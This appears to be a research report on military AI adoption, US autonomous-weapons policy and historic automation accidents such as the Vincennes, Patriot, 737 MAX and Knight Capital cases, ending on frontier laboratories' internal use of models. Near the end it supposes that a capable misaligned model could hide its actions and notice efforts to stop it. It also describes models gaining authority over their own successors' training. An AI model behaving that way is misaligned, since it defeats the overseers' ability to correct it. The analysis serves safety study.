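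Engineers first check that the drone meets its specification (developmental testing), and then ordinary troops use it in conditions as close to combat as possible (operational testing). A drone that finds every radar on a test range might still fail if somebody jams it or a tired crew misreads the display. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons.

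Government lawyers also review whether troops could use the drone within the law of war. The armed services write doctrine on how units should use it and train its operators. Finally, a commander decides whether to use it in a particular operation, under rules of engagement that vary from war to war. According to Steckler, pilots in Iraq in the early 2000s waited about five minutes for permission to fire, while pilots in Afghanistan in the late 2010s waited up to an hour.

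Anyone along this path can delay a system. In 2024, during fighting between the US Navy and Yemen's Houthi movement, a warship's captain put off installing an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Steckler attributes the captain's distrust to a lack of doctrine and training. Without them, waiting was probably safer.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

For autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 adds a senior review. Under the January 2023 version, three senior officials must approve a weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it reaches the troops. For the second approval, they must verify that the tests were realistic and allowed for enemy action. They must also verify that operators have clear procedures for switching off the weapon's functions and that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough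 to correct unintended behaviour, both of which bear directly on loss of control. If engineers later change the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work.

Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, who also co-authored the aircraft-identification experiment described earlier, told reporters when the directive came out that it doesn't ban any weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). Its best-known requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person must judge the situation before deploying the weapon but need not approve each attack.

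The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need. The waiver covers only the two approvals and the checks attached to them. The directive's testing and legal review requirements are in other sections, so an urgently needed weapon should still have to meet them. Congress has since legislated on the notification of such waivers (AGORA database of AI laws, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*).

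The following table shows which systems the directive covers. Other policies may still require tests for the systems it leaves out.

| System | Testing and legal review under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that chooses and attacks vehicles by itself | Yes | Yes, twice |
| Ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles while an operator supervises | Yes | No |
| Missile that homes in on a target an operator chose | Yes | No |
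| Software that recommends targets to staff | No | No |
| Autonomous cyber weapon | No | No |
| Unarmed surveillance drone | No | No |

Targeting software falls outside the directive because it isn't itself a weapon. A missile with the same functions, such as pointing out targets to an operator and ranking them, would count as a semi-autonomous weapon and need testing. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, Maven would have to pass the directive's tests, though it still wouldn't need the senior review as long as people chose the targets. Agreement may take time, since Tan (2026) observes in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

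### Why adoption is slow

According to Horowitz's "adoption-capacity theory", as summarised by Steckler, how quickly an armed force adopts a technology depends on how much it has to reorganise as well as how much it can spend. Buying drones is easier than using them on a large scale, which requires a service to rewrite its doctrine, retrain its units and persuade senior officers to sideline the aircraft on which they built their careers.

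In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the political scientist Jon Lindsay and the economist Avi Goldfarb argue that AI works well only where an institution can supply good data and clear judgements about what it wants. Routine administration often meets both conditions, but combat seldom does, because the enemy interferes with the data and commanders have to weigh conflicting aims. The US Army has trouble with its data even without enemy interference. In 2024 the manager of one of its main AI projects said the data was in "pretty tough shape", scattered and unlabelled.

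Steckler gives the most detailed account of what slows the US military down, using autonomous drones as the main example. The paper describes eight barriers: technical limits, culture, bureaucracy, politics, industrial capacity, testing, integration into units, and human oversight. In 2023 the Biden administration promised thousands of autonomous systems within two years through its Replicator programme. By the deadline in August 2025 the programme had delivered only hundreds, most of them a model that costs about $100,000, whereas most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Simpler changes can also be slow, as with the Army's new fitness test, which took 12 years.

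Some of this slowness comes from caution. The Navy's Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, first flew a year after the contract award, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019, after six years of further development and safety assessments. The Navy then grounded the fleet for months after a series of accidents in 2020.

But only two of Steckler's barriers, testing and oversight, are mainly meant to prevent harm. Most of the others, such as budget disputes in Congress or a shortage of batteries made outside China, delay safe systems as much as dangerous ones. Some institutional habits may make failures worse. From 2014 the Army paired its Apache helicopters with the Shadow, an ageing drone that took too long to launch and could not fly in weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows behind when they deployed. The Army still kept the programme until 2025,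 partly because its culture rewards officers who persist and report success. It named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for the squadron's commitment to the pairing.

An army that takes ten years to abandon a drone its pilots won't use may also be slow to act on warnings about a faulty AI system. In the formula, this resistance to change lowers N but may raise m, the chance that people miss a problem until it is too late.

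### "Normal" and "abnormal" technology

Sullivan (2026), who teaches law at the US Military Academy, argues in *Military AI as ‘Abnormal’ Technology* that the military is moving faster than the rest of society and that the usual constraints on it are weak. Sullivan is responding to Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, because institutions avoid risk and have trouble fitting new tools into old routines. The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest, because Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for military AI, which they say has "unique dynamics that require a deeper analysis". Sullivan tries to provide that analysis.

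Competition partly explains why armed forces adopt AI less cautiously than hospitals do. A hospital that waits for better evidence about a diagnostic tool usually loses little, and a doctor who relies on an unproven one may face a lawsuit. An army that waits may face an enemy that has already adopted AI. Since nobody knows how large an advantage AI will give, each side has reason to prepare for the worst and adopt early.

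Sullivan also argues that people outside the armed forces bear most of the consequences when military AI fails. A company whose hiring software discriminates can be sued. When a military project fails, taxpayers cover the loss, and when targeting software fails, civilians near the target may die.

More civilians may die even when the software makes no mistakes. The law of war limits the civilian harm that an attacker may expect from each strike, but not the total from all strikes. Suppose every strike is lawful and is expected to kill two bystanders. An army that finds 50 such targets a year would kill 100 bystanders a year. If software lets it find 100 targets a day, it would kill 200 on the first day.

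The argument about who is harmed by errors is weaker for weapons that operate near an army's own troops. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle may kill the soldiers who launched it, and Steckler doubts that any commander would accept that risk for long. Targeting software is different because its worst errors happen far from the people who use it.

Sullivan's remaining concern is secrecy. A judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, but after an airstrike it may be impossible to establish who was in the building, and classification keeps outsiders from the data that would help. Military researchers found that misidentification caused about half of the incidents of civilian harm between 2007 and 2012, and that people's tendency to see what they expected was a recurring problem. Such errors are hard to correct if nobody outside the chain of command can look for them. The Minab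 strike partly supports Sullivan's point, since most of what the public knows about its causes comes from leaks.

But frontier laboratories share all of these conditions to some degree. They race one another, much of the risk they create falls on outsiders, and they keep their strongest models private. Sullivan's comparison with hospitals and ordinary businesses is convincing, but it doesn't show that armed forces face weaker restraints than the companies that build the models.

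### The push for speed since 2025

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut the staff of its operational test office by nearly 74% and its budget by 80%, according to Steckler. Under Directive 3000.09, this office oversees the standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, judges whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, and decides what data to collect once a weapon is in use. The directive's requirements did not change, but far fewer people remained to carry them out. Two former directors of the office warned that troops could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most".

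On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for what the administration calls the Department of War (2026). In a passage quoted by Sullivan, he tells the department to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He also tells officials to review the funding of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI, which gives a commander who doubts a system a financial reason to use it anyway.

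The strategy makes rapid updates a main criterion for future purchases. Suppliers should make it possible to deploy their latest models within 30 days of public release, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). That leaves little time to look for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a model fails less than once in 1,000 cases, testers need about 3,000 consecutive trials without a failure. A team that can run and score 100 realistic trials a day would need the whole 30 days. To establish a failure rate below one in 10,000, the team would need 300 days, and by then the laboratory would probably have released a newer model. Automated tests run faster, but people still have to decide what counts as a correct answer in a future war.

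The strategy also set up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from a statute. Hegseth said the department would remove obstacles in areas including test and evaluation, and that "we are blowing up these barriers", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Directive 3000.09 is a department policy rather than a statute, so the board may be able to waive the testing rules that the directive's own waiver leaves in place.

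The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's order of 5 June, tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which is close to what researchers mean by control. It calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and plans for an AI test range. It gives the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09.

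The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This protects soldiers from a supplier that withdraws its product during a war, but it also prevents a laboratory that discovers a dangerous flaw in its model from shutting down the military version by itself. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* notes that the memorandum places accountability within the chain of command and not with outside regulators. Correcting such a flaw would then depend on the same organisation that is under orders to move quickly.

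A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the dangers of rushing an update to the directive. Gallego (2026) warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing allied troops or civilians, in the hope that the host country would then close its bases to American forces. If he is right, the military itself would suffer some of the harm from a failure, which gives commanders a selfish reason to test thoroughly.

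Orders to move faster don't always work. An Army history of attempts to reform defence procurement between 1960 and 2009 found only minor improvements. Trump's memorandum is meant to close a gap between the AI available to the public and to national security staff, which suggests that the military has often been behind. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that in November Hegseth was still trying to shorten the approval process for weapons that shoot down drones.

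Hegseth has also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. He announced it on 30 September 2026, and a Pentagon memo sets a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial capability, according to Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The new command needs legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act. A year is fast for a reorganisation of this size, but AI models will have changed considerably by then.

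Software has spread much faster than autonomous drones. Maven's users doubled within a year, while there is no public evidence that the Pentagon uses any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Horowitz's theory would predict this, since a headquarters can add a program to its computers without buying new aircraft or retraining a brigade. This is awkward for safety because the strictest review applies to weapons that are being adopted slowly anyway, while the systems spreading fastest fall outside the directive.

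### Ukraine, Israel and China

Before 2022, Ukraine took one to two years to test and approve an unmanned system, but it can now do so in as little as two weeks. One soldier told Steckler that if a new system goes wrong, "we simply stop using it". A government-backed programme called Test in Ukraine also lets foreign companies try out their products at the front. Sullivan sees this as a clear case of shifting risk onto others, because Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the consequences if a product fails.

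Ukraine is in some ways more careful than this suggests. It still uses human pilots for its drones, and trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025, because people outperform fully autonomous systems. Its quick trials also suit cheap drones, because soldiers can usually see when one has crashed or missed. Such trials suit targeting software less well, because soldiers may never find out that it has marked the wrong person, and a short trial is unlikely to reveal a rare flaw.

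Israel's use of AI in Gaza fits Sullivan's account better, because any errors harmed Palestinians and outsiders can't check how many there were. The Israeli military was already using Habsora in May 2021, more than two years before the much larger war in Gaza began. The United States also expanded its use of Maven during a war with Iran that did not threaten American survival. Armed forces can evidently overcome the institutional barriers to adopting decision-support software without facing an existential threat.

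China is harder to judge. Trump's memorandum asserts that America's competitors use military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but offers no evidence. China faces fewer industrial obstacles, since its manufacturers supply over 80% of the world's commercial drones. Its army is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt enemies' data and exploit weaknesses in their algorithms, so at least some Chinese planners understand how such systems fail. None of this shows how thoroughly China tests its own systems. American officials may still hurry because they believe China is reckless, whether or not it is.

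A total war between major powers would speed up the adoption of autonomous weapons too. Steckler expects political objections to disappear first and approvals to speed up soon afterwards. Testing would also get shorter, although commanders would still insist on some minimum level of safety for their own troops. Delays in supplying equipment can also lead to deaths. In Iraq and Afghanistan, hundreds of American soldiers and marines died while waiting for vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs.

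But war would weaken some barriers more than others. Shortages of batteries, rare earths and basic chips would persist, because a country can't build those industries in a few months. So the barriers most likely to survive would not help catch faulty systems, while testing, which can, would be under pressure from the start. Steckler recommends strengthening testing in peacetime by hiring specialists to attack the military's own systems as an enemy would, for example by poisoning their training data and fooling their sensors.

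## Automation accidents in military and civilian systems

Armed forces, airlines and trading firms have used automation for decades, and investigators have closely studied many accidents involving it. The machines were much simpler than today's AI models, but the accidents show how long people take to notice that a machine has gone wrong and what keeps them from correcting it.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

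In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have accidents however well people run them. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes the two properties these systems combine. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. A post office is loosely coupled, since a jammed sorting machine only delays some letters.

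Perrow also thought that safety devices could make matters worse by adding complexity. In 1966 a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed in a Michigan reactor as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Other researchers answered that some organisations run hazardous technology for years with very few accidents. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and power grids, and called them high-reliability organisations. *High reliability organizations* (2019) lists the features these were supposed to share: leaders put safety first, important functions have backups, the people closest to a problem have authority to act on it, and everyone trains constantly and learns from near misses.

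Dulac and colleagues criticize both theories. Perrow considered backups almost the only way to make a system safer, but engineers can also simplify it or loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. Air traffic control is therefore not tightly coupled, which makes it a poor counterexample to Perrow's theory. The researchers who offered that counterexample also studied aircraft carriers, but in peacetime, when a captain could cancel flights in bad weather with little consequence. In war, a captain may have to launch them anyway.

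### Sagan's study of US nuclear forces

The political scientist Scott Sagan treated the theories as rival predictions about American nuclear forces during the Cold War. These forces were a hard test for Perrow's theory because they had strict discipline, plenty of money and many backups, and had never set off a nuclear weapon by accident. Sagan searched declassified archives for near-disasters.

One of his cases is the January 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs near Thule, Greenland. The bomber was monitoring an early-warning radar to help prevent false alarms. If headquarters lost contact with the radar, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a broken cable. But if the bomber had crashed into the radar station, headquarters would have lost contact with both at once, and a nuclear explosion there would have looked like the start of a war.

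In *The limits of safety* (1993), Sagan concluded that backups, discipline and learning from mistakes had not made the arsenal safe. Organisations misunderstood some incidents and covered up others, which limited what they could learn. Sagan says at the end of the book that the armed forces had done worse than people knew but better than anyone should have expected, and that the problems did not come from incompetence (quoted in Milan, 2016, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*).

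Near misses alone can't settle the dispute between Sagan and high-reliability theory, because a defender of the theory could reply that each one ended safely, so the safeguards worked. The cover-ups are stronger evidence for Sagan, because an organisation that hides its near misses lacks something the theory says it needs.

### The USS Vincennes and the USS Gettysburg

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing about 290 people. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar and controls the ship's missiles, tracked the airliner correctly throughout. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the ship's data tapes show an aircraft climbing steadily inside a commercial air route and transmitting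 a civilian code.

The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter diving towards them. An operator had briefly picked up a military code, possibly from another aircraft on the ground at the airport, which the Iranian air force also used. Another crew member then kept reporting that the aircraft was descending while his console showed it climbing. Two Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack reject information that doesn't fit.

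The captain's main adviser on air threats would have seen the mistake if he had looked at his console, which showed the correct altitude, but he passed on the shouted reports because he trusted the people making them. The large displays that the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be an airliner. The captain decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the aircraft was detected, and he had less than a minute to make that decision. According to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the crew of the USS Sides, a nearby American ship, judged the aircraft non-hostile seconds before the launch.

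Senior officers disagreed about how much the false altitude mattered. The head of Central Command thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway, because the aircraft was heading straight for the ship and had not answered its warnings. Crowe also said, correctly, that Aegis had "performed as designed". But under that design the crew had to find the aircraft's altitude while under fire, and Crowe recommended better displays.

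On 22 December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, fired at two American F/A-18 jets coming in to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before the missile hit, the missile fired at the other jet missed by about 100 feet, and nobody died.

This time some equipment had failed. The system that tells friendly aircraft from hostile ones was not working, and the sailors on watch didn't know it, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. A data link that shares aircraft positions had also dropped out repeatedly. The crew thought that all friendly aircraft had landed and that the jets were cruise missiles fired by the Houthi movement in Yemen. Marine Corps Times reports that somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, yet the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire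 for almost five minutes after the first report. The Navy later found the identification fault on its other Aegis ships too, and has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis.

The crew had also practised little with the carrier group. Their ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025). In the next five months the Truman collided with a merchant ship and lost two more jets, one of which rolled out of the hangar during a sharp turn. Investigators blamed the collision partly on fatigue and a "just get it done" atmosphere. Carriers are the favourite example of high-reliability theorists, so this deployment strongly supports the objection that they had observed carriers only in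 peacetime.

### The Patriot in 1991 and 2003

In 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage a Scud missile that killed 28 soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second and lost a little precision when it converted the count, causing a timing error that grew for as long as the computer ran. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the radar was looking for its target about 55 metres from the right place after eight hours. After 100 hours, roughly how long this battery had been running, it was off by 687 metres.

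The Army had designed the Patriot to run for only a few hours in one place. Israeli crews recorded the drift, and the Patriot office in Alabama received their data on 11 February. Programmers released a fix five days later. On 21 February the office warned users about "very long run times" but didn't say how long was too long, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to cause a failure. The Israeli data implied a limit of about 20 hours, and a restart, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have cleared the error. The Scud hit on 25 February, and the new software arrived the next day.

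In 2003 the Patriot had the opposite problem and fired at friendly aircraft. On 22 March, early in the Iraq war, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed both its crew. The software had classified the descending jet as a radar-homing missile. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) lists the failures that had to coincide. The software defined such missiles too broadly, and the jet's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery lacked one set of identification codes and its main communications equipment, which was still on its way from the United States. The soldiers had about a minute to decide and had been trained to trust the system.

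Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that people could check again before a launch. On 2 April, interference produced a false missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so one of them fired as soon as its launcher was ready. The missile searched for a target and hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. The standby procedure, added as a safeguard, had created a new way to fire by accident, much as Perrow would have predicted.

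But the accident was foreseeable. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley, an engineering psychologist who had worked on the Patriot since the 1970s, describes warning the Army about automatic mode in 1992. Hawley says the Army instead cut training and used less experienced crews. An official who had investigated the shootdowns later read Hawley's old paper and said it "predicted everything". Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that officers had also lost the habit of tracking friendly aircraft after 12 years of training mainly against ballistic missiles.

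### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and one in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft's flight-control software, MCAS, pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On both flights that sensor gave a false reading, so the software repeatedly pushed the nose down.

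The pilots of the Indonesian flight didn't know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had left it out of their manual. Boeing had assumed that pilots would treat the symptoms as a familiar fault and switch off the motor within seconds. Another crew had switched it off on the same aircraft the day before, but it took them several minutes and help from an off-duty pilot in the cockpit.

After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let the aircraft keep flying and told airlines to remind pilots of the procedure. Its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The Ethiopian pilots tried the procedure, but they were flying too fast to bring the nose up by hand. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the first crash and after regulators in China and Europe had done so. Boeing eventually admitted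 that its employees had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

### Automated trading

Knight Capital, a large American trading firm, installed new software in 2012, but a technician forgot to put it on one of the firm's eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, old code on that server began sending orders without registering that they had already been filled. Knight lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes.

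Internal systems had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before trading began, but nobody treated them as warnings. Engineers then assumed that the new software was at fault and removed it from the seven servers that were working properly, which spread the error to all eight. Like the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to ready, they made things worse because they misunderstood what the machine was doing.

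In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which involved many firms, the Dow Jones index fell by almost 1,000 points before recovering most of the loss. American regulators traced the crash to an investment fund's automated program for selling $4.1 billion of futures contracts tied to the stock market. The program set its pace by trading volume and ignored the price. High-speed traders bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Some economists put more of the blame on the high-speed traders, and prosecutors later charged a British trader with placing fake orders that day.

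About 13 minutes after the program started selling, the Chicago exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the futures for five seconds, without anyone having to understand the cause, and prices began to recover. A pause loosens the coupling, which is the kind of remedy Dulac and colleagues recommend. But a five-second pause is safer for an exchange than for a ship that may be under missile attack.

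### Uber's self-driving test car

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and restarted its prediction of her path with each change. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

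Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving and relied on a human operator to intervene, but the operator was looking at a phone. Hawley's account of the Patriot describes the same weakness in soldiers, who had to sit through nearly a whole day of boredom and then react within a minute. Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to do this reliably and says that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

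### Submarines and airliners

The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, is the best military example of lasting improvement. The Navy created it after the USS Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard. Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy had lost 16 submarines outside combat. It has since lost one, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which SUBSAFE had not certified.

SUBSAFE aims only to keep water out of the hull and ensure that a flooding submarine can surface. Builders must document the material and workmanship of every relevant part. The manager responsible for cost and schedule can't overrule the engineers who set the technical standards, and a separate safety office audits both. Hawley counts nuclear submarines among the high-reliability organisations but excludes Patriot units. He adds that such organisations often need their own culture, which can put them at odds with the larger force.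 SUBSAFE deals mainly with pipes, valves and steel, which behave much more predictably than software.

Commercial aviation has improved even more, despite the 737 MAX. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra estimate that a passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. Aircraft carry flight recorders, independent investigators publish their findings, and American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The MAX crashes happened where these arrangements were weakest, because the FAA had delegated much of the checking of the aircraft to Boeing.

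### Comparing the tolls

The table shows what each accident cost and how quickly people corrected the fault.

| Case | Deaths | Other losses | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 290 | Airliner | None in the 7 minutes before the decision to fire |
| Patriot, 1991 | 28 | Barracks hit | Fix arrived 15 days after the Army received data on the fault |
| Patriot, 2003 | 3 | Two jets | Second shootdown 11 days after the first |
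| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | 0 | One jet | Almost 5 minutes without a cease-fire order |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | 346 | Two airliners | US grounding 135 days after the first crash |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | 0 | Over $460 million | About 45 minutes |
| Flash crash, 2010 | 0 | Mostly temporary | Automatic pause after about 13 minutes |
| Uber test car, 2018 | 1 | None | None in the 5.6 seconds before impact |

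The military cases add up to 321 deaths and the civilian ones to 347, but these similar totals don't show that the two settings are equally dangerous. One case dominates each total, with the Vincennes accounting for 290 of the military deaths and the 737 MAX for 346 of the civilian ones. The cases are also famous accidents, not a random sample.

A fair comparison must account for exposure, or how often each system had a chance to fail. Dulac and colleagues call for accident rates over a common period of operation, and note that carrier landings have a fairly high accident rate despite their reputation for reliability. Exposure figures for military systems are rarely public, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, gives some for the Patriot missile system in 2003. There were about 60 Patriot units and 41,000 coalition flights, and the units engaged nine real enemy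 missiles.

The accident rate depends on what one counts. The Patriot mistakenly shot down about one in every 20,000 coalition flights. The board estimates that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, which would put the rate near or below one in a million. But two of the system's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The 737 MAX made roughly half a million flights before its grounding and crashed about once every 250,000 flights. Those crashes killed more than 100 times as many people as the Patriot's mistaken shootdowns in 2003, but a coalition flight was about 12 times as likely to end in a Patriot shootdown as a MAX flight was to end in a crash.

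Armed forces also report their accidents differently from companies. In his first public account of the Vincennes shootdown, Crowe wrongly said the airliner was diving outside its air route, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. The Navy took almost a year to publish its Gettysburg investigation and blacked out the names and penalties. Military claims of success can also be doubtful. GAO testified that the evidence did not support the Army's claim that Patriots had succeeded against 70% of Iraqi Scuds in the 1991 war. Companies such as Boeing have hidden failures too, but a crashed airliner leaves flight recorders and an exchange keeps a record of every trade.

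Deaths from military accidents are hardest to count when the victims are outsiders. In three of the four military cases, the victims or near victims were American or allied, so their own side had strong reason to investigate. The Vincennes killed foreigners, but they were on a scheduled flight whose disappearance would have been noticed. People killed in a mistaken airstrike on a house may never be recorded, and after Minab even the number of dead was disputed. The military total is therefore probably too low, by an unknown amount.

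### Whether hierarchy helped

Hierarchy let the armed forces impose a correction quickly once someone senior had decided on one. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. The FAA took much longer to ground the 737 MAX. But the Air Force's order largely took the Patriot out of the war, because ballistic missiles arrive so quickly that there may be no time to ask permission. Hawley thinks it was lucky that Iraq had no more missiles to fire.

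Rank was much less useful for noticing the error. The Army didn't act on Hawley's warnings for 11 years. On the Gettysburg, Navy investigators found a lack of "forceful backup", according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025). Forceful backup means speaking up, even to a superior, when something is going wrong. On the Vincennes, by contrast, senior officers believed their juniors too readily, so a rule that juniors must be free to speak would not have helped.

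The more successful arrangements gave somebody outside the mission the power to say no. SUBSAFE's engineers can refuse to certify a submarine no matter how much the fleet wants it, and the exchange's pause needed no one's permission. By this standard, the Pentagon's cuts to its operational test office, described earlier, are a change for the worse.

### Lessons for general-purpose models

The lessons about people probably apply to the use of AI models with little change. An officer who trusts a chatbot's summary is in much the same position as the adviser on the Vincennes who trusted a shouted altitude. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that in high-risk uses the people and the AI system must work together as a high-reliability organisation. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes that AI research adopt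 some of the habits of such organisations, including a preoccupation with failure.

The lessons about fixing machines are much harder to apply to AI. GAO could calculate exactly how far the Patriot's radar would drift after any number of hours, and the Army could test the repair. Nobody can yet do the same for a language model. Jensen and colleagues found with their crisis scenarios that a model may answer the same question differently each time. High-reliability organisations are supposed to have nearly complete technical knowledge of their equipment, but no user of a frontier model knows it that well. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) expects AI to make normal accidents more common because it makes systems harder for their operators to understand.

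AI could also remove some old weaknesses. A model that monitored the Vincennes's consoles might have flagged that the reported altitude contradicted the radar. But it would be one more system for a crew to trust, and the Patriot's second shootdown shows that an added check can cause an accident.

None of these machines was misaligned in the way that worries AI researchers. The program in the flash crash came closest, because it followed its instructions exactly but worked against what its owners wanted. But it couldn't hide what it was doing or notice that someone was trying to stop it. A capable model might do both, so correcting a misaligned one would probably take longer than the times in the table. The Nautilus Institute's *An engineering perspective on avoiding inadvertent nuclear war* takes the strictest view, that AI should be kept out of nuclear command systems altogether because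 engineers can't yet provide the assurance those systems need.

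## Frontier laboratories, where dangerous capability first appears

The case for ranking frontier laboratories above armed forces is that laboratories have the models first. The company that trains a frontier model uses it, sometimes for months, before an army, a bank or a power company gets access. If a model is dangerous mainly because of what it can do, the danger starts inside the laboratory, before anyone has connected the model to a weapon.

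### From training to the first customer

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of this argument. Once a company has trained a model, it can give access to all its staff, selected teams or only a few executives. Other AI systems may use the model too. These users can have much more freedom than customers will. An employee may be able to rewrite the standing instructions that shape the model's behaviour, or train modified versions that the company struggles to keep track of.

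The company also decides what work to give the model, and it has a strong reason to choose AI research because researchers are its scarcest and most valuable workers. To do that research, the model needs access to the company's code, to computing power for experiments and eventually to the training of its own successor. Stix and colleagues expect companies to give models more authority as long as doing so speeds up progress.

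A laboratory releases a model to customers last, if at all, since it may gain more by keeping its best model from rivals. In early 2026, the models laboratories used internally were about two months ahead of public ones, according to CNAS's *Washington Can’t Afford to Ignore AI’s Warning Shot* (2026). The Pentagon wants to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of public release. Even if it succeeds, its staff could be using models about three months behind the laboratories' own.

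Outsiders can see very little of this early period, when only the company uses the model and the public can't yet find its faults. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that most legal duties also begin only when a company releases a system.

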